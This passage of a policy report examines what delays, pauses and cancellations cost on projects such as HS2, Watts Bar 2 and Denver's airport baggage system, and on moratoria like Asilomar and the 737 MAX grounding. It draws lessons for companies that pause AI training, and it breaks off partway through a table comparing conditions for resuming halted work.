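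In his 2014 overview, Flyvbjerg applies the steeper line to London's Crossrail railway, then a $26 billion project, and concludes that a one-year delay would cost $1.2 billion. The line that accounts for region would give about $850 million. Both figures cover only construction. When a project runs late, interest accumulates on its loans and the owner waits longer for income, so the full cost is higher. The Channel Tunnel's construction cost 80 percent more than planned, and its financing cost 140 percent more.

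The equations don't apply to very long pauses, because the researchers excluded the longest projects. They also don't cover time before the decision to build, when few workers or machines would be idle. Flyvbjerg recommends keeping construction short but warns against rushing the planning beforehand. He wants planners to decide early whether a project should go ahead.

### Late projects and troubled projects

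Flyvbjerg and colleagues write that each year of delay on a billion-dollar project would cost $46 million on average. Their data don't quite support this, because the study measured how long each project took, not how late it was. A tunnel that took eight years as planned counts the same as one planned for five years that finished three years late.

In *Different Cost Performance* (2013), a study of 78 Dutch transport projects, cost overruns rose by 3.74 percentage points for each year of duration, close to Flyvbjerg's result. But the projects that finished late had taken 7.7 years on average and those that finished on time 6.5, a difference that could be due to chance. A project's length was therefore a poor guide to whether it was delayed.

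Working out how much delay adds to cost is harder than measuring lateness, because the same trouble can make a project both late and expensive. If engineers digging a tunnel hit unexpectedly soft ground, they need more time to dig and more concrete to hold the tunnel up. They would have needed the extra concrete even if they had finished on time.

A correlation between how long projects take and how far they run over budget can mislead about the cost of a pause. Suppose half the projects in a sample go well, take five years and run 10 percent over budget, while the other half hit bad ground, take eight years and run 40 percent over. A line through these data rises by ten percentage points a year. But if the owner of a sound project stopped it for a year for an unrelated reason, the pause might add only 3 percent of the budget, for guards, storage and idle staff. The line would overestimate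 the cost of that pause by a factor of about three.

Cost overruns can also cause pauses. Flyvbjerg describes a common pattern in which a project's costs outgrow its budget and the owner then pauses it to reorganise or find more money. Paused projects would therefore look expensive in the statistics even if pausing cost nothing.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues considered whether complexity might explain both long durations and large overruns. They saw no sign of this in their sample but admitted that complexity is hard to measure. Their regression is a reasonable basis for thinking that a long project is likely to go over budget. Estimating what a pause itself costs requires data on projects slowed for reasons unrelated to their condition.

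### Weapons bought more slowly than planned

US weapons programmes come closer to this, because the Pentagon often slows production to save money when its budget is tight. A weapon then arrives late even if nothing is wrong with it. Hale (1987) presented early results of a Congressional Budget Office (CBO) study of these stretch-outs.

The CBO looked at 40 major weapons over five years. On average, the Pentagon bought only 84 percent of the number it had originally planned, and factories ran at about half their maximum rate. Budget cuts were probably the cause in many cases, but some delays came from problems with the weapons themselves. Development of the AMRAAM missile ran two years late, and production of several other missiles stopped because of concerns about quality.

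For 13 missiles and aircraft, the CBO compiled estimates of how much cheaper each unit would become if the factory worked faster. They include the following:

| Weapon | Increase in yearly production | Fall in cost per unit | Who made the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MX missile | 60% | 29% | Air Force |
| C-17 transport aircraft | 50% | 22% | Air Force |
| Phoenix missile | 50% | 19% | Manufacturer |
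| Maverick missile | 50% | 12% | Air Force |
| F-14D fighter | 50% | 5% | CBO |
| KC-135R aircraft conversion | 44% | 3% | Air Force |

These figures also show the cost of going slowly. If a Maverick is 12 percent cheaper at the faster rate, it is about 14 percent more expensive at the slower one.

The estimates vary with who made them. The CBO's three estimates, based on budget data, were between 5 and 7 percent. The largest estimates all came from the Air Force or a manufacturer, both of which had reasons to want faster purchases. Fewer than half of the weapons in the CBO's data showed a statistically significant effect, though Hale notes that design changes and support costs may have hidden the effect in others. The evidence therefore supports a moderate extra cost for many weapons and a large one for only a few.

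Slower buying also saves money in the short term, and how much that matters depends on the discount rate applied to future savings. The CBO calculated that buying 84 F-15E fighters a year instead of 48 would eventually save $610 million. Discounting future savings by 2 percent a year reduces that figure to $330 million. At 10 percent, the rate the Pentagon had to use, faster buying costs $380 million more than slower buying.

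### Where the extra money goes

A project's fixed costs continue when the work slows. Suppose a missile factory costs $60 million a year to keep open, and each missile needs another $1 million in parts and labour. At 100 missiles a year, each costs $1.6 million. At 50, each costs $2.2 million, because the fixed cost is spread over half as many missiles. If production stops but the factory stays open, the owner still pays $60 million a year.

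Slow production is also less efficient. Factories lose bulk discounts on parts, workers switch between jobs more often, and expensive labour-saving machines are no longer worth buying. Contractors told the CBO that stretch-outs sometimes forced them to lay off trained workers. They also had to store parts they had ordered far in advance, some of which became useless when engineers changed the design.

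Longer schedules give customers more opportunities to change their minds. *Concurrent Weapons Development and Production* (1988), another CBO study, notes that a tight schedule forces a programme to avoid major design changes and helps keep the workforce stable. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Costly Alternative to Controlling Cost* describes an Air Force review of past programmes in which stretch-outs raised overhead and customers kept changing the requirements for weapons late in development.

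Prices and labour markets also change during a delay, so a project that stops for two years has to hire and buy at the prices it finds when it resumes. In testimony on Navy shipbuilding, Labs (2026) names workforce problems and inflation after the COVID-19 pandemic among the reasons ships have become more expensive. The Navy's 2025 shipbuilding plan sets aside more than $10 billion for cost growth on ships that Congress had already fully funded.

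The loss of staff matters most for risk. If the people who understand a system's faults leave during a pause, the project may be less safe as well as more expensive when it resumes. None of these studies measured this effect. An AI company that paused training could move its researchers to safety work, whereas a closed shipyard has little other work for its welders.

Slowing down and stopping have different effects on a team. Hale points out that slow production can keep engineers together, because a factory that finishes its order quickly may have no work until the next weapon is ready. Slow production also makes mistakes cheaper to correct. If engineers find a fault after the factory has built 50 aircraft instead of 200, they have fewer to recall, and the government can still cancel the rest.

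Advance notice lowers the cost of slowing down. *Aircraft Unit Costs*, a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, estimated how much more each aircraft would cost if the Pentagon suddenly cut its orders. It notes that the increases can be much smaller when contractors have time to plan and are willing to reduce their overhead. A pause that a company schedules months ahead should therefore cost less than an emergency halt of the same length, which gives staff and suppliers no time to prepare.

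## Case studies of large projects that were stopped, restarted or cut back

Averages can't separate the effects of a delay from those of the problem that caused it. Case studies do this somewhat better because they record why the owner stopped, what people did in the meantime and what happened afterwards. The cases here are a British railway, an American nuclear reactor and an airport baggage system. All three are famous for going wrong, so they are not a fair sample, and only the reactor could have caused a major disaster. We can't use them to estimate how much a pause lowers the risk of catastrophe, but they do show whether owners used the time to solve the problem that made them stop.

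### High Speed 2 and the pause at Euston

High Speed 2 (HS2) is a railway that the British government planned to build from London to Birmingham and then to Manchester and Leeds. The Department for Transport pays for it, and a state-owned company, HS2 Ltd, builds it. The London terminus will be at Euston, a crowded site. Network Rail also wants to redevelop the existing station there, and a property company plans to build homes and offices above and around both stations.

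In April 2020, HS2 Ltd set a budget of £2.6 billion for its Euston station, based on a 2015 design with 11 platforms built in two stages. Two months later, it estimated that the design could cost £4.4 billion. In November, the Department for Transport switched to a simpler station with ten platforms built in one stage, at an estimated £3.6 billion. But it did not confirm the plan until autumn 2021, and HS2 Ltd wrote off £106 million of design work it could no longer use. By March 2023, according to the National Audit Office's *High Speed Two* (2023), the estimate for the simpler station had reached £4.8 billion, £0.4 billion more than the estimate for the design it replaced.

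The simpler station may still have been the cheaper one, and HS2 Ltd may have underestimated the cost of both designs. Both estimates had a margin of 20 percent below to 30 percent above, so a final cost of £5 billion would have fit either. The £3.6 billion figure came from very early design work and could have been wrong by a factor of two. Either way, the cut did not bring the station within its budget.

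In March 2023, the government paused new construction at the station for two years. The immediate reason was inflation. In 2020, HS2 Ltd's forecasting tool had predicted that prices would fall by 1 percent by August 2022, but a later forecast for the same period showed a rise of about 18 percent. The department had a fixed annual budget, so it deferred work and planned to use the time to find a design it could afford.

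Officials knew that the pause would cost money because contractors would have to send staff away and bring them back, contracts would need changing, and the site would need managing for longer. In the options they studied, stopping more work could raise the programme's final cost.

The department fixed some of the problems at Euston. The organisations on the site had disagreed about basics such as the size and position of the bus station, and none of them could settle disputes between the projects. By 2026 they had agreed on a high-level plan for the site, with six HS2 platforms and room for more. In April 2026 the department also set up a company to direct all the work, although it did not yet have a permanent chief executive.

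The design is taking much longer than two years. The National Audit Office's *High Speed Two reset* (2026) gives the end of 2031 as the target for detailed designs, and May 2040 to December 2043 as the expected range for trains to reach Euston. Work on the tunnels into Euston began in early 2026, but the station has to wait for a private investor, which the department hopes to find in the early 2030s. Nobody can say how much of this delay, or of its cost, the pause caused, because the government also changed the station's size and how it would pay for it.

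### The cancelled northern phase

The government deferred the section from Birmingham to Crewe at the same time as Euston station. Seven months later, in October 2023, it cancelled all of Phase 2, the planned route north of Birmingham, including that section. It cited rising costs and repeated delays on Phase 1, between London and Birmingham, and changes in travel since the pandemic. According to the National Audit Office's *HS2* (2024), neither HS2 Ltd nor other rail organisations took part in the decision.

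Closing down Phase 2 was fairly cheap because serious construction had not begun. HS2 Ltd had drilled boreholes and moved some pipes. In 2024 it expected to spend up to £100 million restoring the land, but that estimate has since fallen below £40 million. By March 2026, the programme had spent £2.6 billion on Phase 2, including £643 million on land and property, some of which the department can sell.

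The cancellation harmed the part of the railway that was kept. HS2 Ltd had ordered trains that would run as two 200-metre units joined together, but the existing stations north of Birmingham are too small for them. A single unit carries fewer passengers than the trains it would replace and will be slower on some stretches of the old line. The department expects the old line to be full by the mid-2030s, a problem that HS2 was supposed to solve. In Birmingham, builders are finishing platforms that HS2 will not use, because changing the plan would cost more.

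The most troubled construction work was all in Phase 1 of HS2, so it stayed in the project. According to the Public Accounts Committee's *Delivering HS2 and Euston* (2026), a parliamentary committee found in 2024 that the shortened railway was very poor value for money.

The cancellation may turn out to have been an unplanned pause. In January 2026, the government announced that it would keep some of the land for a future line between Birmingham and Manchester. Vickers (2026) reports in *Inside The Government's Plan To Restore HS2's Birmingham-Manchester Link* that Andy Burnham, who objected to the cancellation and has since become prime minister, wants to restore the link. Murison noted in *The new Bradford station can connect a generation to the opportunities* that the government had not confirmed how it would do this.

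### A reset while construction continued

In January 2025, HS2 Ltd and the department began a "reset" of what remained of the project. They are revising the budget, schedule, contracts and management while construction continues. The reset is due to end in spring 2027 and is expected to cost £153 million. Mark Wild, the new chief executive, concluded early on that construction had started too soon and that the contracts had not produced the performance HS2 Ltd expected.

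| Date of estimate | Cost of London to Birmingham, 2019 prices | Full service from Euston |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £35–45 billion | 2031–2036 |
| 2023 | £45–54 billion | No date |
| 2026 | £70.9–82.2 billion | 2040–2043 |

HS2's latest cost estimate is much higher than its 2020 budget, but the reset did not cause most of the increase. HS2 Ltd attributes about a third of the increase to inflation, another third to underestimation and 23 percent to inefficient work. The rest is for necessary work that the original plan left out. Much of this cost would have emerged eventually. When an estimate rises after a pause or review, part of the increase may only reflect a more careful estimate.

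HS2 Ltd did learn useful things about its costs. In 2024, it tried to renegotiate its main contracts and failed, partly because it did not understand what the work was costing. In March 2025, it was on average 21 months behind in checking its main contractors' costs, with a backlog of nearly £5 billion. Checks have since identified about £500 million in costs that fell outside the contracts or lacked records.

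By December 2026, two major HS2 contractors had agreed new contracts, according to BDC Magazine's *HS2 finishes two-mile-long Bucks railway cutting in record year for earthworks* (2026). One was more than 40 percent ahead of its earthmoving target for the year. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the reset is working, because the summer was unusually dry and the contractor had been preparing for years.

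The reset shows that an owner can correct some problems without stopping work. But the National Audit Office warned that the chance to save money on the main construction contracts was shrinking quickly, because contractors were finishing the work while HS2 Ltd was still negotiating.

### Watts Bar 2, finished after three decades

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a power company owned by the US government, began building two reactors at Watts Bar in Tennessee in 1973. In 1985 it stopped work on the second, which it considered about 80 percent complete. Demand for electricity had grown more slowly than expected, and the TVA had serious quality problems across its nuclear programme. It concentrated on the first reactor, which entered service in 1996, and used parts from the second elsewhere.

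In 2007, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) decided to finish its Watts Bar 2 nuclear reactor, estimating that the work would take about five years and cost $2.5 billion. In 2012, it raised the estimate to between $4 billion and $4.5 billion and delayed completion to 2015, blaming a poor initial estimate and weak planning and oversight. The reactor entered commercial service in October 2016, 31 years after construction stopped, and finishing it had cost about $4.7 billion.

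The "80 percent" figure was misleading because it described how much the TVA had built by 1985, and engineers in 2007 had to find out which of the old parts still worked and met current rules. Some problems surfaced only after the restart. The condenser, which turns used steam back into water, dated from the original construction. Part of it failed in March 2017 and kept the reactor out of service for about four months. In 2022, the TVA replaced the reactor's steam generators, which were also an old design, after less than six years of operation.

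Watts Bar 2 benefited from some of what the industry learned during the halt. Its engineers could draw on years of operating experience from an almost identical reactor next door. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, American regulators required better protection against a long loss of power, and the TVA added this before Watts Bar 2 started. But most of this knowledge came from reactors that kept running, including those at Fukushima. The industry would have gained it without the halt, though the halt meant that Watts Bar 2 never ran without the new protection.

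### What to preserve during a halt

In publications including *Management of Delayed Nuclear Power Plant Projects* (1999), the International Atomic Energy Agency advises owners in the TVA's position to treat the delay as a phase of the project with its own plan and budget. The owner has to protect the equipment, keep the records, retain key staff and keep up with licensing requirements.

Equipment deteriorates even when nobody uses it. Moisture corrodes pipes, rubber seals harden, and heavy rotating parts can bend if they rest in one position for too long. Workers therefore have to keep machinery dry, turn shafts regularly and inspect what they have stored. If the owner takes parts for another plant, somebody has to record what is missing.

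Records matter because the owner of a nuclear plant has to prove that the plant is sound. If the inspection certificate for a good pipe weld is lost, the owner must inspect the weld again, which may cost more than the original work if the weld is now behind a concrete wall. An owner that closes its archive to save money may later have to pay again for much of the plant.

Staff know things that are not in the records, such as why an engineer rejected an apparently better design. An owner can't keep thousands of builders waiting, but it can keep a small team that understands the plant and can train others. Regulators may also change the licensing rules during the halt. If engineers follow these changes as they happen, the owner knows what a restart will require before committing money to it.

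The owner of a halted project saves money each year by letting guards, archivists and engineers go, but the cost of restarting grows. If a restart is unlikely, paying to preserve the project may not be worthwhile, so the owner has to judge early whether it is pausing the project or abandoning it.

### Denver's automated baggage system

Denver planned to open a new airport in October 1993. In 1992 the city hired BAE Automated Systems to build a baggage system for the whole airport for about $193 million. Thousands of computer-controlled carts would carry suitcases along miles of track between the check-in desks and three concourses. Nobody had built a system like this on that scale, and BAE had less than two years to do it in a building that was already under construction.

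The city postponed the opening several times. In a demonstration for journalists in spring 1994, the system crushed bags and threw them off the carts. The rest of the airport was almost ready, but it couldn't open without a way to move luggage. The delay cost the city around $1 million a day, much of it interest on its debts.

The city hired the German consultancy Logplan to examine the system, and in August 1994 the mayor announced a conventional alternative with conveyor belts, tugs and carts. The alternative cost about $50 million, roughly as much as seven weeks of delay. The airport opened on 28 February 1995, sixteen months late, with the automated system serving only United Airlines' departing flights from one concourse. Workers moved nearly all other baggage by conventional means. United abandoned the automated system in 2005 to save about $1 million a month in maintenance.

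Engineers improved the system during the delay, but never enough for it to do what the city had ordered. The city had made opening the rest of the airport conditional on this one experimental system. The airport opened because the city dropped that condition, which it could have done much earlier.

### When a smaller project is an easier one

Whether a smaller project is easier to finish depends on what made the original one hard. At Denver's airport, the hard part was coordinating thousands of baggage carts across three concourses. The cut removed most of that difficulty, and passengers' bags still reached the plane, though more slowly than planned.

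HS2 was similarly cut back in May 2026, when the department agreed to lower the trains' maximum speed from 360 to 320 km/h, close to the top speeds in the rest of Europe. It also dropped automatic train operation, which no other railway had used in this way, and chose a signalling system already proven elsewhere. HS2 Ltd had risked paying for long tests at 360 km/h and then finding that the railway could not run safely at that speed. The company expects the changes to save £1 billion to £2.5 billion and bring the opening forward by at least a year.

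Slower journeys will reduce the railway's benefits by about £1.3 billion, which is more than the cut will save if the savings are near the bottom of the range. Even then, the cut may be worthwhile because it removes a technical risk. The tunnels and bridges will still meet the requirements for 360 km/h because builders had already started on them.

Cancelling Phase 2 of HS2 removed the part of the railway that would have relieved the crowded northern line, and left the difficult tunnels, the Euston site and the badly performing contracts in place. The Department for Transport saved the future cost of Phase 2, which may have been a good reason to cancel it, but the remaining project was no easier to build. HS2 Ltd also found in early 2025 that it had not adapted its organisation to the smaller programme and still had too many people at headquarters.

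Cutting scope during construction can cause delay, because engineers have to redesign whatever connected to the missing part. GI Hub, an infrastructure organisation set up by the G20, studied seven transport projects in North America, Australia and Europe whose scope changed substantially during construction. Each change cost the public authority more than $5 million, and one cost over $150 million. All seven projects took longer, even though six of the authorities made their changes within a year of signing the financing. However, the sample includes only large changes and doesn't separate additions from cuts, so it shows that such changes are disruptive even early on, but not that a smaller project takes longer than a larger one.

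Some cuts only postpone work. In 2022 the Department for Transport asked HS2 Ltd to consider leaving some Euston platforms unfinished until later services needed them. This would have reduced spending at first but cost more overall, because builders would have had to return to a working station. Postponing difficult work in this way may also make it harder.

### Why organisations find it hard to stop

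Escalation of commitment is the tendency to put more into a failing course of action because one has already chosen it. Barry Staw tested this in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) by having 240 business students play executives investing a company's research money. Some chose which of two divisions to fund, while others learned that a predecessor had chosen. They then heard how the funded division had performed and divided a further $20 million between the two.

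Students who had made the first choice and learned that it had gone badly gave their division about $13 million on average, while the other groups gave less than $10 million. Staw attributed the difference to people trying to justify their earlier decision by making it succeed. The students had no careers or real money at stake, so the experiment isolates the effect of personal responsibility but doesn't show how strong that effect is in an actual company.

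Denver's experience shows how an organisation can withdraw from a troubled project. *De-escalating Information Technology Projects* (2000), by Ramiro Montealegre and Mark Keil, divides the process into four phases. The organisation recognises that it has a problem, re-examines its course, looks for an alternative, and then carries out an exit. The failed demonstration and mounting debts forced Denver to recognise its problem, the consultants re-examined the system, and the conventional equipment gave the city an alternative. The phases are a useful description but not a proven method, because they come from one case described after its outcome was known.

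It is often hard to tell escalation from a sensible decision to finish. The usual advice is to ignore sunk costs, which cannot be recovered, and compare only future costs and benefits. This can favour finishing a project that would not have been worth starting, as HS2 shows. If the department had known the current costs in 2020, it would have expected only 30 to 40 pence of benefit for each pound spent. In 2026, it estimated that each further pound spent on completing the railway would bring between £1.50 and £6.40 of benefit.

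The case for finishing HS2 improved partly because the department had already spent so much and partly because stopping had become so expensive. HS2 Ltd estimates that cancelling the railway and making the sites safe would cost £33 billion to £58 billion, compared with £46.8 billion to £61.7 billion to complete it. At the midpoints of these ranges, finishing the railway would cost only about £9 billion more than cancelling it.

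The reasoning is sound, but it depends mostly on the cancellation estimate, which is very uncertain. In 2023 the department estimated the equivalent cost at around £11 billion. HS2 Ltd, which produced the new figure, would lose its purpose if the government cancelled the railway. The National Audit Office did not audit the calculation and found no comparable project to check it against. The department said the government relied only on the ratio being above 1.5, not on the upper end of the range.

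### What carries over to AI

Applying these cases to AI is mostly inference, because AI projects differ from them in ways that affect both the cost and the danger of a pause. The clearest difference is that a half-built tunnel earns nothing, whereas an AI company can use its chips to serve customers while it halts training. This should make a pause cheaper for the company, at least until rivals offer something better. But serving customers keeps existing models in use, and they continue to add state hazard. Watts Bar 2 had no nuclear fuel during its halt, so it could not have a nuclear accident. The closest equivalent in AI would be a company that stopped training and also switched off its existing models.

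When a construction company restarts a project, it faces higher prices and has to rebuild its workforce, so its main worry is that work will resume too slowly. An AI company might instead resume too fast if more compute and better methods have accumulated during the pause, so it should decide during the pause how quickly it will restart.

Abandoning a training run should also be much cheaper than abandoning HS2, since there are no tunnels to fill or farms to restore. The company loses the computation it has already used, but it can immediately use the chips for other work. An AI company therefore has little basis for arguing that it must finish a dangerous model because stopping would cost almost as much as finishing it.

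Some of the atomic energy agency's advice probably applies to AI with small changes. A model's weights do not deteriorate, but they are of limited use to safety researchers if nobody recorded how the company trained the model or what went wrong in its tests. After a long pause, the company might prefer to train a new model with newer methods, as the TVA eventually had to replace old equipment. The most important knowledge would then be whatever also applies to the new model. Much of it would be in the heads of the staff, who could leave for competitors that were still training models. An industry-wide pause would remove that temptation, though researchers might still leave for other fields.

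While Watts Bar 2 stood unfinished, the nuclear industry learned from reactors that kept operating. An AI company that paused alone could likewise learn from its rivals' failures, if they published them. If all companies paused, they would have to learn from existing models and deliberate experiments. This is another drawback of a pause by everyone, because learning would be slower for some questions, but it would be much safer if the failures could be catastrophic.

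AI companies seem likely to face the same pressure to restart, and competition may make it stronger. Denver owed interest every day its airport stayed closed, and an AI company has to keep paying for data centres it ordered for future models. Staw's experiment suggests that the executive who approved a model may be a poor judge of whether to resume training it. An outside assessor could help, as the consultants did in Denver, but the city also needed another way to move luggage. For an AI company, the alternative might be to keep selling an older model that it has good reason to consider safe, which would let it pay its bills without finishing the new one.

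## Moratoria and groundings of other dangerous technologies

Owners usually stop railways and baggage systems because of money. Scientists and governments have also stopped technologies because they feared for people's lives, and those halts are closer to an AI pause. Four well-known examples are the halts to recombinant DNA experiments, research that makes viruses more dangerous, nuclear tests and Boeing 737 MAX flights. They differ in what stopped, what people learned during the halt and what happened afterwards. In most of them, it is hard to tell whether the danger fell.

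### Recombinant DNA, 1974–75

By 1973, biologists could make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to DNA from another. They usually copied it in *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Some worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape from a laboratory and spread. The Stanford biochemist Paul Berg had already postponed such an experiment in 1971, after a colleague at another institution objected (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*).

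In the letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (July 1974) asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". The deferral was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to keep the new molecules from spreading. They also called for an international meeting early the next year, which set a date for reviewing the issue.

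Many scientists protested the recombinant DNA moratorium, but *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that everyone observed it. It was easier to observe because the field was small, most of its money came from a few public agencies, and nobody was selling anything made with the technique.

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide whether to resume the experiments they had deferred. They had learned very little about the hazard in the seven months since the letter. Fredrickson points out that the answers would ultimately have to come from those same experiments. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* concedes that scientists knew little about whether laboratory bacteria survive in the outside world, and even less about whether foreign DNA would help them survive there.

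The 1975 Asilomar meeting found a way for recombinant DNA research to resume while its risks were still unknown. Biologists realised that they could breed bacteria too weak to live outside a laboratory, which they expected to make the work safer by many orders of magnitude. They also sorted experiments into four levels of risk and matched each with precautions, which ranged from wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench to working behind air locks and showering on the way out. They still ruled out a few experiments, including any with DNA from the most dangerous pathogens.

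On the last morning, the participants agreed overwhelmingly that work should proceed with safeguards and that "the pause is over". Only four or five opposed the final statement, including James Watson and Stanley Cohen, who had both signed the letter asking for the pause. Cohen complained that he was being asked to support a text he had not seen. The next day, a committee of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

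### Was there any danger to reduce?

Scientists soon came to think they had overestimated the danger. By early 1978 they had carried out more than 250 investigations with recombinant DNA and seen no sign of harm. Experts in infectious disease agreed that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not colonise a normal human gut, and unaltered bacteria generally outcompeted altered ones. Twenty years and millions of experiments later, Berg and Singer wrote that the overwhelming opinion by then was that the people who had seen no risk at all were right.

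If the recombinant DNA experiments were never dangerous, the moratorium on them prevented no accidents. Researchers still had to find scarce high-security laboratories for work that turned out to be harmless, and the rules were not loosened much until the end of 1978. Fredrickson describes half a decade of quarrels in town meetings, Congress and the courts. According to Distillations, Berg was asked on television in 1977 whether he would do the same again. He said it had been the right thing to do at the time, but he didn't know what he would answer now.

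The safety record is not quite conclusive, because scientists carried out the early experiments under strict rules that may have prevented accidents. But biologists also tested whether altered bacteria survive, and they found that species exchange DNA in nature. Laboratories later dropped most of the precautions without incident. The original danger was therefore probably very small.

Fredrickson does not think Asilomar should be judged by later evidence of safety, since nobody there could have known about it. That is a good defence of the decision, just as it is sensible to leave a building after a bomb threat even if there was no bomb. But it doesn't show that the moratorium made anyone safer. The pause and the rules lowered the probability of a disaster as judged on the evidence of 1974, but we now have evidence that this probability was already very low.

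Berg and Singer see another benefit in how the rules started strict and loosened as scientists learned more. They also believe that the scientists' caution helped avert restrictive national laws. But the loosening may also have been partly political, since much of the uncertainty persisted while the commercial promise of biotechnology grew quickly. The date on which a regulator relaxes a rule is therefore imperfect evidence of when the activity became safe.

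### The pause on gain-of-function funding

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger traits. In the disputed experiments, researchers make viruses more contagious or harmful, hoping to recognise dangerous mutations before they arise in nature. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at government laboratories, the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for research likely to have these effects on influenza, SARS or MERS viruses.

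The halt covered only some of the research. Work under government contracts stopped, but the U.S. government only asked scientists with existing grants to pause voluntarily, and the funding rule did not apply to privately funded laboratories. The head of a funding agency could also exempt research urgently necessary for public health or national security. Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, said that the pause had affected 21 proposed studies and that 10 of them eventually received money through exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* (2017).

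The government expected the pause to last less than a year, with six months for advisers to weigh risks and benefits and three more for officials to write a policy. It lasted more than three years. The NIH lifted it in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted a framework for reviewing the riskiest proposals before funding them. The framework required a panel to consider whether the potential benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question equally well.

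Collins did not think this was a very significant change. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a critic of the research, called the framework "a small step forward" because it at least made the review formal. But he thought the requirement that there be no safer method had a loophole. Only a dangerous experiment can show whether a certain virus could become highly contagious, so a scientist who asks that question can truthfully say no safer method exists.

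According to HHS, the panel has reviewed only four projects. The pause had interrupted two of them, and their scientists had spent the money on other research in the meantime. In 2018 the panel approved the original work on both, with changes meant to reduce the risk and increase the benefit, and funding resumed in 2019. The pause mostly postponed the danger from these two projects by more than four years, and any reduction in risk came from the changes. The panel rejected the dangerous parts of the other two proposals, in 2019 and 2024. Those refusals removed a risk, at least from federally funded work, but they resulted from the new rules, not the pause.

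Four reviews over so many years could mean that few scientists propose such work or that agencies fail to refer it. GAO, Congress's audit agency, found in 2023 that the framework did not explain when an agency should "reasonably anticipate" a more dangerous virus. HHS therefore could not be sure it saw every relevant proposal, as MeriTalk reported.

In May 2025 a presidential order called for stricter oversight of dangerous gain-of-function research, and in June the NIH again suspended funding for it until a new policy was in place. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found broad agreement that such research can endanger the public, but no agreement on how far it has led directly to vaccines or treatments. GAO has also recommended that a single federal body assess the combined risk from all high-containment laboratories, including private ones, but as of December 2025 the government had not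 set one up. Without such an assessment, nobody can say whether either suspension lowered the risk nationwide or whether some of the work continued with other funding.

### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61

From November 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain refrained from testing nuclear weapons while their diplomats negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva, but all three went on designing and building them. France, which had not joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

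The countries learned things during the halt, but some of what they learned made an agreement harder to reach. American scientists studied data from underground tests just before the halt and concluded that small explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than experts had believed in the summer of 1958. They also found that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. The United States responded with a big research programme on detection, which was useful later. At Los Alamos, scientists used experiments with almost no nuclear yield to check that warheads would not explode in an accident.

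The moratorium on nuclear tests did not resolve the military contest between the United States and the Soviet Union, which was the reason for the tests. The United States wanted inspections on Soviet territory, which Soviet leaders regarded as spying. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. The Soviet Union announced its own resumption at the end of August 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, and exploded a bomb within two days. The United States resumed testing in September, and in October the Soviet Union tested the most powerful weapon ever built, with a yield of about 50 megatons.

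| Year | Nuclear tests by all countries |
|---|---|
| 1957 | 55 |
| 1958 | 116 |
| 1959 | 0 |
| 1960 | 3 |
| 1961 | 71 |
| 1962 | 178 |

From 1959 to 1962, the countries averaged 63 nuclear tests a year, slightly more than in 1957 and about half as many as in 1958, when they hurried to finish before the moratorium. During the halt, weapons designers accumulated ideas they could not try out, a form of overhang. The halt therefore seems to have postponed many tests, although nobody knows how many there would have been without it. The countries might have tested heavily in a tense year like 1962 anyway.

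A long series of tests takes months to prepare, so the Soviet Union must have begun preparing while it was still observing the moratorium. In March 1962 President Kennedy therefore said the United States would never again offer one without inspections. A more favorable view of the moratorium is that the talks begun in 1958 led to the treaty of 1963, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. That treaty worked partly because it left out underground tests, which were hard to detect, so the rivals could keep competing while giving up the most harmful kinds of testing.

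The treaty also had a measurable effect. Bomb tests had nearly doubled the amount of radioactive carbon in the air of the Northern Hemisphere, and that amount fell steadily after the main powers moved their tests underground. Fallout harms people gradually and leaves traces everywhere, but no instrument could show whether the moratorium had made nuclear war less likely.

### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2019–20

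Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty sensor sent false readings to software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down until the pilots lost control. The software relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash happened before Boeing had finished. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft, and the FAA did so on 13 March 2019.

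The FAA allowed the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020, after 20 months. By then, Boeing had changed MCAS so that it compared both sensors, activated only once per event and could not overpower the pilot. Before an aircraft could carry passengers, its airline had to install the new software, reroute some wiring, test the sensors and make a check flight, and the pilots had to train in a simulator. Boeing had hoped to finish much sooner, but the long review also found weaknesses in the flight computers and wiring that had played no part in the crashes, and a shorter review would probably have missed them.

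The aircraft could not crash while it was grounded, and airlines carried many of their passengers on other types with better safety records.

Critics doubted that the grounding was thorough enough, since it focused more on the aircraft than on the company that built it. An accident in January 2024 supported their concern. A panel blew out of an almost new 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it in place. Nobody died, but the FAA grounded that version again for inspections. The 2019 grounding had corrected the fault engineers were looking for and a few related ones, but it could not correct how Boeing assembled its aircraft years later.

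### What has to happen before work resumes

The four halts had very different conditions for ending.

| Halt | Condition for resuming | Expected length | Actual length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Better knowledge of the hazard or adequate containment | Until a meeting early in 1975 | 7 months |
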